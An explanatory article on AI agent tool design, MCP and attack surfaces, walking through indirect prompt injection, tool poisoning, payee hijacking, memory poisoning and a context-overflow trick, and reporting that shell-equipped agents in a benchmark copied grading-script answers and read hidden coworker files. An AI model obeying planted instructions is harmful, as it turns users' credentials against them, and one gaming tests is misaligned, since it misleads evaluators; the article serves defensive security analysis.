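# How the design of an AI agent's tools changes what an attacker can do with them

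## How a language model calls a tool

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. On its own it cannot look up today's weather, open a file or pay a bill. An AI agent can, because its developers have connected a model to other software and given it a way to request operations from that software. Each of these operations is called a tool. Some tools do one fixed thing, such as fetching a forecast. Others, such as a command line or control over a whole screen, can do almost anything that a person at the same computer could. Developers choose tools partly for how much work they let the agent finish unsupervised. That choice also affects what an attacker can achieve by putting misleading text where the agent will read it.

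In function calling, a model outputs a tool's name and arguments as structured data for other software to execute. That software, called the harness, is ordinary code around the model that provides it with tools, checks and runs its calls, and returns the results.

### One call from start to finish

Suppose a user asks an assistant about the weather in Paris. The harness sends the model this question together with a description of every tool on offer. For a weather tool, simplified from the one in OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, the description might look like this:

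```json
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Current weather for one city.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "city":  {"type": "string"},
      "units": {"type": "string", "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"]}
    },
    "required": ["city", "units"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The notation is JSON, a common format for structured data. The schema, under `parameters`, formally describes the tool's arguments and their types. This schema requires two text arguments and allows only two values for the second. The model does not receive the tool's code, only its name, description and schema.

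Developers of such models train them to respond, where a tool would help, with a request in a fixed form:

```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "call_id": "call_01",
  "name": "get_weather",
  "arguments": "{\"city\": \"Paris\", \"units\": \"celsius\"}"
}
```

Nothing has happened in the outside world yet. The model has produced a few lines of text that fit a pattern, and the harness has to act on them. It looks up the name in its own list of functions, reads and checks the arguments, and runs the matching code, which here queries a weather service. If the model has output a name that is not on the list, the lookup fails and nothing runs. OpenAI also offers a strict mode that holds the model's output to the schema, so that a call with a missing argument, or with "kelvin" as the unit, should not occur. The harness then puts the answer into a message with the same identifier:

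```json
{
  "type": "function_call_output",
  "call_id": "call_01",
  "output": "{\"temperature\": 25, \"unit\": \"C\"}"
}
```

The identifier is there because a model may request several calls in one response. The harness then sends the model a second request containing the tool description, the user's question, the model's own call and the result. The model can then tell the user that it is 25 degrees in Paris, or it can request another call, in which case the harness repeats the process.

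### The model proposes and the harness executes

*Tools*, part of the manual for LLM, a command-line program that works with many language models, defines a tool as a function that the model can request. The code that called the model then executes the function.

Every check on an agent's actions can therefore happen after the model requests a call and before the harness runs it. The harness can compare an argument with a list of permitted values, ask a person to approve the call, run the code in a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what the code can reach) or refuse the call. It can also narrow the options before the model produces anything. OpenAI, for example, lets developers forbid tool calls for a given request, force the model to use a particular tool, or restrict it to a subset of the tools it knows about. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, recommends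 treating the model as an "untrusted code generator" whose output needs validation before anything runs. According to the survey, built-in guardrails help, but operators should assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

Schema validation compares a call with the tool's description, so it stops malformed requests but lets well-formed bad ones through. If the user asked about Paris and the model outputs "Rome", the call is still valid under the schema. To catch the error, the harness would need some record of what the user wanted, which the schema doesn't contain. Dividing the work between the model and the harness also gives no protection unless the harness checks the call before running it. Short sample programs tend to skip this check and run whatever the model outputs.

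### From research prototypes to a shared protocol

Researchers made models call tools before companies sold the feature. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) describes two early methods. ReAct, from 2022, has a model alternate written reasoning with actions and gives it an observation from the environment after each action. Toolformer, from early 2023, trained a model to decide which API (an interface that one program offers to others) to call, when to call it and what arguments to pass.

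In June 2023 OpenAI built the idea into its commercial models. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, described the new feature in *OpenAI: Function calling and other API updates* on the day it was announced. The developer sends a schema, the model returns JSON, and the developer's code runs the function and passes back the result. Willison considered it effectively an implementation of ReAct.

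AutoGPT and BabyAGI, open-source programs released the same year, kept the loop going without a person between steps. Dehghantanha describes such a loop as one in which the agent plans, selects a tool, executes the call and updates its state, then repeats these steps until it reaches the goal, runs out of budget or refuses. This pattern is now routine, and OpenAI tells developers that an application can continue for as many tool calls as the task requires. Nobody reads the individual calls of such an agent unless the harness pauses for approval.

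With plain function calling, each developer writes the tool descriptions and the code behind them, so a company that wants its service to work with ten assistants may need ten connectors. In November 2024 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets separate servers offer tools to agents. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented it as a single protocol to replace these fragmented integrations.

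An MCP server is a program that can run on the user's own machine or on another company's. The harness, which MCP's documents call the host, contains one client for each server. The client sends the message `tools/list` and gets back the names, descriptions and schemas of the server's tools. When the model outputs a call, the client forwards it to the server as `tools/call` and receives a result or an error. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the MCP specification, gives the example of a call with a departure date in the past. The server returns an explanation of the error, and the client should pass it to the model so that the model can try another date.

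Under MCP, as under plain function calling, the model reads tool descriptions as text and outputs a tool's name and arguments. With plain function calling, the developer of the harness normally writes both the description and the code, but with MCP a third party may supply both, and the list of tools may change while the agent is in use. A dishonest server operator can hide instructions to the model in a description, an attack that researchers call tool poisoning.

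The Model Context Protocol (MCP) site says that, by design, the full conversation stays with the host, and a server should not be able to read it or see into other servers. The specification also says that a person "should" always be able to deny a call, but its binding rules use "must", so a harness with no approval step still conforms. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guide from the US National Security Agency, cites the protocol's own documentation, which says that MCP cannot enforce its security principles at the protocol level. The agency found that many implementations omit authentication.

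These gaps matter more because so many developers use the protocol. The NSA guide calls it the de facto standard. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) project counted close to half a billion downloads a month across its main software kits.

### Why planted instructions work

The user's question, the tool descriptions and the tool results come from different parties, and the harness keeps them in separate fields, but the model receives them as one sequence of tokens, called its context. OpenAI explains that its system inserts function definitions into the system message, the block of standing instructions at the top of the context. A tool's result is typically a string, which the model interprets like any other text.

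*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) represents the model's computation as F(p ‖ d), where F is the model, p is the prompt that states the task, and d is the data the task concerns. The application joins p and d into one string, an operation written ‖, and nothing prevents whoever wrote d from including instructions of their own.

In the same notation, if c is an agent's context so far, the model's next call is a = F(c). The harness runs the call, obtains a result r, and continues with the longer context c ‖ a ‖ r. The result is then part of the model's input at every later step, as long as it stays in the context, so it can affect calls to unrelated tools. MCP keeps servers from reading each other's data, but their results still enter the same model context.

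Indirect prompt injection exploits this. An attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a web page, an e-mail or a tool result, hoping the agent will obey them. Greshake and colleagues introduced the concept in 2023. Researchers had mostly assumed until then that the person attacking a model was the person typing to it, but Greshake and colleagues showed that the attacker needs no access to the conversation. One of their tests targeted Bing Chat, Microsoft's assistant, which could read the page open in the user's browser. Text on the page could steer the model even when it was invisible to the user. In the weather example, a weather service could return the temperature followed by a sentence telling the assistant to forward the user's latest e-mails, and the harness would pass along both.

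Developers have tried to restore the lost boundary with role tags, special markers that label each stretch of the context as coming from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself. They train models to give text with a tool label less weight than text with a user label. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examines how these labels affect the model's internal activations. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags and trained a simple classifier to recover the tag from the activations. Since the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then ran it on an ordinary conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. With correct tags, the classifier gave the model's reasoning passages an average probability of 85% of being the model's own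 reasoning. The figure was 83% without any tags and 85% when the whole conversation was labelled as user text, which shows that the style of these passages affected the classification more than their labels did.

Ye and colleagues also made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to send out private data. The share that succeeded rose from 2% where the measured confusion of roles was lowest to 70% where it was highest. In another of their tests, an agent with a secret file had to summarise a web page containing a fake user command. Most of the models tested, all from 2025, followed the command in 0 to 2% of attempts, though gpt-oss-20b did so in 26%. The researchers attribute much of the models' resistance to memory of familiar attacks, which would help little against an unfamiliar one.

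SQL injection exploits a similar weakness in databases. An attacker types a database command into a web form that expects, say, a name, and the database executes it. Parameterised queries prevent this by passing the command and the values separately, so the database never interprets a value as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models may never get an equivalent, because they have no separate channel for commands and only predict the next token from all the tokens before it. Training and labelling can lower the odds of a successful attack but, on this argument, cannot bring them to zero.

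### The confused deputy

Security engineers called this kind of failure a "confused deputy" long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user chose the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the records.

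The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did. According to Hardy, the compiler ran with both its own permissions and the user's, and had no way to indicate which of them a given write relied on. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its rights to do what they have no right to do themselves. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. A user who can only pass capabilities to the compiler cannot direct it to a file that the user has no right to change.

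An agent resembles the compiler because it runs with the user's accounts and passwords and reads text from strangers. MCP contains a small example of the same problem. Since July 2026 the protocol has had no sessions, so a server that needs to keep a shopping basket between calls returns an identifier, which the model copies into later calls. The specification describes this identifier as "a name, not a capability" and advises servers with authentication to check the caller's rights on every call, because otherwise anyone who obtained the identifier could use the basket.

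An agent is harder to fix than Tymshare's compiler. Tymshare could patch the compiler because separate pieces of code wrote the statistics and the debugging output, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. A model, however, produces all its calls in the same way from the same context. David C therefore describes it as an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises developers to focus on setting fixed limits to what the system can do.

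The damage a confused agent can do depends on its permissions. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. David C suggests estimating the damage by imagining the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. An attacker could do little with only a weather lookup, but with a command line could do whatever the account behind it is allowed to do.

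## What the level of abstraction of a tool means

A tool's level of abstraction is how far its design fixes in advance what a call will do. The level is high for a single-purpose function such as a weather lookup, where the model chooses only a city and a unit. It is low for a general-purpose tool such as a shell, the program behind a command line, because the model writes the whole command.

What an attacker can gain from a tool depends on its reachable effects: everything that some call to it could bring about, given its possible arguments and the credentials behind it. Write X for the set of arguments that the tool accepts, c for the credentials, and e(x, c) for the effect of a call with arguments x. The reachable effects are then

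R(c) = { e(x, c) : x ∈ X }

The tool's designer determines X and e, and whoever issues the credentials determines c. If two tools could do the same job with the same credentials, one is more abstract than the other if its reachable effects are only part of the other's. Some pairs can't be ranked this way because each tool can do something the other cannot.

### One refund, six tools

Suppose an online shop has a support agent that reads customers' e-mails. A customer writes that order 1042 arrived broken, and the agent has to refund the customer's €60. The shop's developers could give the agent this ability in six ways, listed roughly from most to least abstract.

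| Tool | What the designer fixes | What the model decides |
|---|---|---|
| `refund_order(order_id)` | The operation, the amount and the payee: the server returns the full price to the card that paid | Which order |
| `pay_refund(order_id, amount, payee)` | The operation: a payment out of the shop's refund account | Which order, how much and to whom |
| `shop_api(method, path, body)` | The web service and the login | Which of the service's operations to request, and with what data |
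| `run_program(code)` | A catalogue of functions that the program may call | Which functions to call, in what order, how often and with what data |
| `bash(command)` | The machine and the user account | Every command |
| `screenshot()`, `click(x, y)`, `type(text)` | The browser and the accounts logged in to it | Every click and keystroke |

With `refund_order`, the agent can return the price of an order to the customer who paid for it. If the shop has 10,000 orders, the tool has at most 10,000 different effects. A planted instruction could make the agent refund the wrong order, but the attacker would profit only if they had placed that order. The agent can complete only ordinary full refunds, so if a customer wants €20 back for a scratch, or has closed the card they paid with, a developer must build another tool or an employee must take over.

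`pay_refund` covers both of those cases. It accepts any payee and amounts of up to €500 in steps of one cent, and it has 500 million possible calls for each payee. An attacker whose e-mail misleads the model can carry out within-tool hijacking by changing only the payee and leaving the tool and the order number the same.

`shop_api` sends web requests to the shop's order system. A tool that accepts database queries would be at about the same level. With `shop_api`, the agent could trace the parcel, refund the order, correct an address and cancel a subscription without a new tool. It could also change prices or export the customer list, if the order system lets the agent's login do so.

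With `run_program`, the model writes a program that calls functions from a catalogue, such as `get_order`, `refund_order` and `send_email`. One call can find every order from a faulty batch and refund them all. A misled agent could just as easily refund every order in the shop or e-mail the customer records to a stranger. But the program can only do what the catalogue's functions allow, so with a small catalogue it may be able to do less than `shop_api`.

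`bash` on the shop's server lets the agent write any program it needs. For example, it could reconcile three hundred refunds against a bank statement or extract the text from a scanned receipt. The agent could also read every file the account can read, perhaps including the payment service's keys, and send the contents to any network address the server can contact.

In the browser, the agent opens the shop's administration page, finds the order and presses "Refund". It can also fill in a claim form on the courier's website, which may be the only way to submit a claim. It can do whatever the logged-in employee could do by hand, such as changing the bank account that receives the shop's income. But the browser may not have access to the server's files, and the shell may not have the employee's logins, so neither tool can necessarily do everything the other can.

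The schema of a low-level tool can place very few limits on what the tool does. *Harness Tax for GUI Agents* (2026) describes a desktop-control tool whose main argument is a string of Python code, which must not be blank or exceed 20,000 characters. The harness checks the code for syntax errors and checks the arguments of its scroll commands, but has no list of permitted functions. Unlike the weather schema, this schema allows almost any short program.

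### Granularity, authority, number and autonomy

Four other properties of tools are easy to confuse with the level of abstraction. One is granularity, the number of steps that a single call performs. *CIPO* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes atomic tools, which perform one operation each, from composite skills, which run a sequence of atomic tools in a single call. The shop could build a skill `close_complaint(order_id)` that refunds the order, e-mails a standard apology, informs the warehouse and closes the ticket. One call performs four steps, but the model still chooses only the order number, so the level of abstraction is as high as that of `refund_order`. A mouse click is a single step, but its level of abstraction is low because the designer has not fixed what it will do. The granularity of a shell call varies, since it can contain one command or a hundred.

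Li and colleagues compared composite skills with atomic tools from the same starting points. Skills worked better in 37% of the states they examined and atomic tools in 21%, with little difference in the rest. A skill reduces the number of decisions the model has to make when its routine fits the task, but it can also hide intermediate results that the model needed. In the shop, `close_complaint` would send the apology even if the order record showed that the parcel had never left the warehouse. The fixed sequence has an advantage against attackers, since the model doesn't choose the steps within a skill and so text planted in an intermediate result cannot make it choose a different one.

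Li and colleagues found, however, that common sequences of calls could rarely run as rigid pipelines, because a later step often required a decision, such as which of several search results to open. Some of their skills therefore let the model make that choice through an extra argument, which lowers the level of abstraction a little. The level also depends on where one counts the steps. *AnyAct* (2026), which sorts tools for office programs into atomic, compound and workflow tools, notes that even an atomic tool may set off several smaller operations inside the application.

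Security guides use "granular" in another sense. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, a guide from the community security project OWASP, recommends tools with "more granular functionality" over open-ended ones. There, "granular" tools are ones with a narrower purpose, however many steps they perform.

The second property, authority, is the set of rights a call runs with. OWASP gives the example of a tool that should only read from a database but connects with an account that can also change and delete records. Authority can matter more than the level of abstraction. `bash` in an empty sandbox, with no network or credentials, cannot refund anything, whereas `refund_order` can refund every order in a group of shops if its account covers them all.

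OWASP lists excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy as separate causes of what it calls excessive agency. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that this risk rose from sixth on OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications to third on the 2026 list. In one of OWASP's examples, an assistant summarises incoming e-mail through a plugin that can also send messages. An attacker sends an e-mail instructing the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. The developer could reduce functionality by switching to a plugin that only reads mail, reduce permissions by keeping the plugin but logging in with read-only rights, or reduce autonomy by requiring the user to press "send" on every message.

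The number of tools an agent has is a poor guide to their level of abstraction. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that they had anywhere from a single shell tool to more than 109 built-in tools. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a similar study, describes mini-swe-agent, which can read, search, edit and run code with just a shell tool. It also describes the component of AutoCodeRover that searches for the source of a bug, which has eight tools that can only search and read.

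*GenericAgent* (2026) describes an agent with nine tools and notes that one of them, which runs Python or shell code, could in theory reproduce the functions of the other eight. The designers included those eight to keep the agent efficient and focused, not to extend its abilities. An agent's reachable effects include those of every tool it has, so a single low-level tool can account for nearly all of them. If the shop's agent already has `bash` with access to the payment service, taking away `refund_order` makes refunds less convenient but barely reduces what the agent can do.

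Finally, autonomy is how many steps the agent takes between human checks. Stein (2026) argues in *How are AI agents used?*, a UK AI Security Institute study, that an agent's configuration, not its tools, determines its autonomy. Developers can set up Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to complete many actions from one prompt. The shop could likewise require an employee to approve every `bash` command, or let the agent call `refund_order` unattended while it handles a night's e-mail. Stein cites a survey in which 68% of those deploying agents limited their autonomy, typically to at most ten steps before a person intervened.

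Removing the checks would not let `refund_order` issue partial refunds, so the agent would still stop at the first customer who wanted one. How much an agent can complete alone therefore depends on both its autonomy and what its tools can do.

No classification of tools has become standard. *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, from the US standards institute NIST, reports on a January 2025 workshop of about 140 experts. They proposed seven ways to sort tools, including by what a tool does, what it can access and how much discretion the agent has in using it. Some participants suggested combining several of these.

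### When appearances mislead

The definition is harder to apply to a narrow tool with one free-text field. Suppose the developers extend the first tool to `refund_order(order_id, message)`, and the server e-mails the message to the customer. The amount and the payee are still fixed, but the message can contain anything in the model's context, including another customer's address. An attacker who placed an order could therefore use the tool to extract information. The tool is still highly abstract with respect to payments, but not with respect to what it can disclose.

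The consequences are larger when other software interprets the text as a command. OWASP describes a tool that should run one specific shell command but fails to block others. Its name and description may suggest a single purpose, but it can do anything a shell can. The schema may list an argument of type "string" whether the tool takes a harmless note or a command. To determine the level of abstraction, a reviewer has to check what the code behind the tool does with the argument.

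A short list of tools can also hide many operations. In APEX-Agents, a set of test tasks for office agents, one tool named `mail` takes the name of an action as an argument, and the calendar, spreadsheets and presentations have similar tools. *Agent Tool Interfaces Part 1*, a blog post by seongokryu, describes how the web company Cloudflare offers about 2,500 operations through two tools, `search()` and `execute()`. By the definition, `execute()` has a low level of abstraction, because its designers fixed only the service it addresses and left the choice among thousands of operations to the model. But the operations behind it still have names and defined arguments, so the service can check each request, and a call need not be hard to interpret despite the low level of abstraction.

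An agent that operates a graphical interface through the mouse has a low-level tool, even though the interface looks to a person like the most abstract kind. The designer of a "Refund" button made one press stand for database entries and bank messages that the employee never sees. But the designer of the agent's tool, `click(x, y)`, did not decide which page would be open or which buttons would be on it.

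A tool that lets an agent click anywhere on a screen can still be limited by what the screen gives access to. If a browser could show only one page with one "Refund" button, an attacker could do much the same things with it as with `refund_order`. NIST accordingly treats using a single application's graphical interface, like using an API, as a constrained form of write access, and puts control of a whole computer in a less restricted class.

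Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, built interfaces of this bounded kind. They wrote four programs for tasks such as navigating a simulated building, and an agent operated them by keyboard and mouse. They then offered the same operations as text commands. Across the four tasks, scores for the two versions were within four points of each other on a scale of 100, and the graphical version scored higher on two. Because the operations were the same, the comparison isolates the effect of an interface's form from the effect of what it lets an agent do.

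### Coverage and structure

*Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides computer-using agents by the interface they act through. Tools built on APIs are predictable and efficient, but the agent can do only what someone has built a tool for. Command-line control lets the agent use many existing programs without further development, but an injected command could run code or gain extra privileges. Graphical control works with any application that has a screen interface, including old ones that have no API or command line.

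This division is by channel, so it doesn't exactly match the level of abstraction. `refund_order` and `shop_api` both use an API, but they leave very different choices to the model. The division still helps explain what developers give up for wider coverage. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes a trade between "explicit semantics and interface coverage", in which graphical interfaces reach more software but have weaker structure.

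A tool call is structured, in the sense used here, if its purpose is clear from the call itself. When the model requests `pay_refund(1042, 60, "original card")`, the harness can check the amount against a limit and the payee against the customer's record before any money moves. If it instead requests `click(340, 220)`, the harness has only two coordinates, which may mark "Refund" on one page and "Delete customer" on the next. Zhu and Cai note that the meaning of a click depends on factors such as the window layout, the timing and application state that does not appear on the screen.

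Graphical control had a second drawback, poor performance, which has largely disappeared. The best agent originally scored below 12.2% on OSWorld, a set of 369 desktop tasks, while people scored 72.4%. Gong and colleagues still listed low completion rates among the drawbacks in 2025, but Aggarwal and Welleck cite results in which the strongest agents do as well through the screen as through APIs, or better. The loss of structure remains, because an agent that clicks more accurately still sends the harness only coordinates.

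Developers can recover some of the structure. Gong and colleagues trace buttons and other screen elements to the functions they trigger, and write security rules for those functions. The harness can then treat a click on "Refund" as a call to the refund function. But someone has to analyse each application first, which brings back part of the integration work that graphical control was supposed to avoid.

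*CLI-Anything* (2026) proposes adding a layer of structured commands to graphical programs. An agent would create a document with commands, inspect it as structured data and have the original application produce the final file, with the graphical interface as a fallback. Zhu and Cai also favour structured calls with a graphical fallback, provided that the same rules apply to both. Otherwise the agent can use the fallback to bypass the controls. For example, if `pay_refund` has a limit of €100 but the agent can open the administration page in a browser, it can still enter a refund of €1,000 there.

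### Why designers choose low-level tools

Security guidance recommends narrow tools. OWASP advises developers to avoid open-ended tools where possible, and gives the example of an application that needs to write its output to a file. A shell tool could do this but would also accept any other command, while a purpose-built tool could only write the file. *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, Android Developers' guidance for app developers, also recommends a tool that reads one type of setting over one that can "execute any shell command".

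Developers often choose the shell anyway, partly because support staff, programmers and analysts constantly receive requests that the designer of a narrow tool didn't foresee. A shell or a browser also saves integration work, because the agent can use existing programs and web pages. Models are also fluent with command lines, which seongokryu attributes to the many terminal sessions, manuals and tutorials in their training data. A model that is unsure of a command can read the program's help text and error messages and try again.

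*Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh et al., 2026) measured how much difference the choice makes. The team, mostly at Microsoft, gave the same models the same tasks through different interfaces. The first set of 174 tasks came from TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm with chat, file sharing, code hosting and project tracking. TheAgentCompany had no ready-made set of tools for models, so the researchers wrote 60. The second set, APEX-Agents, had 480 tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Scores give partial credit for unfinished tasks.

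| Tasks and model | Narrow tools only | Shell and narrow tools | Shell only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany, Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.9% | 67.2% | 69.4% |
| TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | 45.3% | 66.3% | 67.1% |
| APEX-Agents, Claude Opus 4.8 | 41.1% | 47.2% | 48.5% |
| APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 | 39.8% | 45.5% | 44.6% |

Agents with the shell also used between 19% and 72% fewer tokens than agents with the narrow tools. For Claude Opus 4.8 on TheAgentCompany, the average cost of a task fell from $1.20 with the narrow tools to $0.37 with the shell. On these tasks, adding the 60 narrow tools to an agent that already had a shell produced no detectable gain.

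The size of the shell's advantage depends on the work and on the catalogue. It was largest in software engineering and smallest in corporate law, where all the interfaces scored about the same. The catalogue's 60 tools covered the operations relevant to the tasks but not everything the shell could do, and a better catalogue might have narrowed the gap. Mak and colleagues also let the models write programs that could call only the catalogue's tools. These programs scored well below the shell, which suggests that the ability to write code does not explain the shell's lead by itself. The shell's access to more operations probably contributed, although on TheAgentCompany only 65% of the calls that ran such programs succeeded, compared with 92% of shell calls.

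During development, some agents with a shell found the grading scripts for the TheAgentCompany benchmark in a public code repository and copied the answers. Others read the files that controlled the simulated coworkers instead of asking the coworkers. The agents did this without anyone planting instructions for them to follow. The researchers had to block access to the repository and encrypt the files before running the final tests. They recommend using the shell alone where an organisation can isolate whatever code the agent runs, and using programs that call tools from a fixed catalogue where security or compliance rules restrict the agent's actions.

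Developers' downloads have shifted towards general-purpose tools. Stein examined 177,436 tools on public MCP servers and had a language model classify each server as narrow-purpose or general-purpose, where general-purpose means access to an open environment such as the web or a whole computer. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the general-purpose share of downloads rose from 41% to 50%. Over the whole period, general-purpose tools made up 14% of published tools but 45% of downloads. The classification is rough, since human experts agreed with the model on 72% of servers, and downloads measure installations, not how often agents called a server. Tools that can change something, such as those that control a browser or execute code, accounted for 94% of general-purpose downloads. Most of the downloaded tools that only read data were narrow-purpose.

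## What makes up the attack surface of an agent

An agent's attack surface is the set of places where an attacker can influence it, plus the effects the attacker can cause from there. The term comes from ordinary software security. In 2003, *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, by Howard, Pincus and Wing, proposed comparing versions of a system by counting "attack opportunities" instead of bugs. A bug count includes only known bugs, but attackers can target a service that runs with full rights even if it has no known flaws. The three compared seven versions of Windows on twenty features that attackers had often exploited, weighting each feature by their own judgement.

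### The Manadhata and Wing metric

Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, replaced the list of Windows features with a rule that works for any program. To attack a program, someone has to send data into it or get data out of it, and three kinds of resource allow this. Methods are the pieces of code that receive data from outside (entry points) or send it out (exit points). Channels are the connections, such as network ports, through which an attacker reaches the methods. Untrusted data items are files, cookies or database records that both the program and the attacker can use, so that the attacker can leave something there for the program to read later. The attack surface measurement of a system s is

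AS(s) = ⟨ Σ der(m), Σ der(c), Σ der(d) ⟩, with m ∈ M, c ∈ C, d ∈ I

Here M is the set of entry and exit points, C the set of channels and I the set of untrusted data items. Σ means the sum over every member of a set, and the angle brackets list the three totals separately. The weight der is the damage potential-effort ratio, which is the harm an attacker could do with a resource divided by the work needed to access it.

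Manadhata and Wing estimate a method's damage potential from the privilege it runs with, because an attacker who takes over a method gains that privilege. They estimate a channel's damage potential from its protocol and a data item's from its type, because only some types, such as files, can contain executable code. The effort an attack takes depends on the access rights the attacker must first obtain.

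Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, tried the method on two mail servers. All the code of one of them, Cyrus, ran under a special account to which they gave a damage value of 4. Of its entry and exit points, 75 were open to anonymous or unidentified users (effort 1), 35 required an ordinary login (effort 3) and 37 an administrator's (effort 4). The total for methods is therefore

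75 × 4/1 + 35 × 4/3 + 37 × 4/4 ≈ 384

The other server, Courier, had a higher total. The researchers reported 522, although the terms they list add up to about 474. Courier also scored worse on data items (72 against 67) but better on channels (2.25 against 3.25), because it opened one fewer network port. The administrator must decide which of the three measures matters most.

Risk analysts usually multiply the consequence of each event by its probability and add up the products. Manadhata and Wing saw no reliable way to estimate how likely a method was to contain an exploitable flaw, so they set every probability to 1, a worst-case assumption that also suits agents. Their totals therefore measure exposure rather than how often attacks succeed.

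### Entry points and exits of an agent

An agent's entry points are all the places from which text reaches the model's context. The shop's refund agent has at least six kinds.

| Entry point | Who can put text there | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| User text | Anyone who can give the agent instructions | An employee pastes in a "helpful prompt" from a forum |
| Retrieved content | Authors of e-mails, web pages and documents | A customer's complaint |
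| Tool descriptions | Whoever runs the server that offers the tool | A courier company's MCP server |
| Tool results | The service behind the tool, and anyone whose text it stores | The "delivery notes" field of an order |
| Error messages | The same people, when a call fails | The courier's stated reason for rejecting a claim |
| Stored memory | Anyone whose text the agent saved earlier | A note that one customer's refunds need no checks |

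*PACE* (2026) lists tests that plant instructions in tool results, in the descriptions of real MCP tools and in the memories that an agent retrieves. Attacks through memory can last longer than attacks through the other entry points. Wibowo and Polyzos (2025), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, advise treating every memory store as a trust boundary, because a malicious record can stay there until a later task retrieves it. They also describe an attack that needs no stored record. The attacker keeps up a long, harmless conversation until the safety instructions at its start no longer fit in the context, then makes the malicious request.

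The exits are the tool calls through which the agent affects something outside itself. They include payments, outbound messages, code execution and writes, which change or delete stored data. Code can perform any of the other actions if it has the necessary credentials and network access. Some calls that seem only to read are exits too. An agent that fetches a web page sends the page's address to someone else's server, and the address can contain a customer's name.

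Dehghantanha treats two trust boundaries between these parts as critical. Outside content crosses one when it enters the context, and the model's output crosses the other when the harness executes it. The security of the whole system depends on what the survey calls the trusted computing base: the model's weights and system prompt, the sandboxes and checking code, the credential store, and the system that indexes internal documents. User input and tool output are not part of this base, even when the tool is the company's own.

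The original metric assigns each method in a mail server its own damage potential and effort. To fit an agent, it must assign effort to entry points and damage potential to exits. Every entry point feeds the same context, so six kinds of entry and four kinds of exit make 24 possible routes. Even if the shop screened every customer e-mail, an attacker could still make it lose money by adding a sentence to the delivery notes.

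Research has concentrated on the agent's inputs. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026) reviewed 85 papers on agent security from 2023 to 2025 in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*. About 66% dealt with attacks on the model's inputs, such as prompt injection. Only four (4.7%) dealt mainly with the output side, which includes tool misuse, code injection and sandbox escape.

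### Scoring the six refund tools

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, measure an agent's attack surface by the tools it can see at each step. They first count the visible tools that can do harm. This count treats a tool that transfers money the same as one that edits a calendar entry, so they also add up risk weights: 0 for tools that only read, 1 for changes that are reversible or do little damage, and 4 for actions that are irreversible, visible to outsiders or move money. With a weight of 4, one high-risk step counts for more than two medium ones, though they note that the order of the weights and the wide gap matter more than the exact number.

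On this scale, all six refund designs get a 4, since each can move money. The weights distinguish a refund tool from a search tool but not `refund_order` from `bash`. To separate those two, the damage value must rise with the effects an attacker can cause through the tool. The values below are illustrative. Effort is 1 if an e-mail from a stranger is enough, and 2 if the attacker must buy something first.

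| Tool | Worst effect within reach | Damage | Effort | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `refund_order` | The price of an order goes back to its buyer | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| `pay_refund` | Up to €500 per call goes to any payee | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| `run_program` | Every order refunded, or customer records e-mailed out | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| `shop_api` | Anything the agent's login can do in the order system | 4 | 1 | 4 |
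| `bash` | Anything the account can do on the server | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| `screenshot`, `click`, `type` | Anything the logged-in employee can do | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The order of `run_program` and `shop_api` would reverse if the catalogue contained a function for changing the shop's bank details. `bash` and the browser both have a 5, although their effects differ.

Counting tools would give a very different ranking. The browser design has three tools and the shell design has one, so the shell would appear to be a third as exposed. An agent that has only `bash` is more exposed than one with twelve narrow tools, each as limited as `refund_order`, because an attacker who misleads the first agent can take over the account on the server, while one who misleads the second can obtain a few refunds. But the tool count is 1 for the first agent and 12 for the second. Adding up the ratios narrows the gap but still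 ranks the agent with narrow tools as more exposed, with a total of 6 against 5 for the shell.

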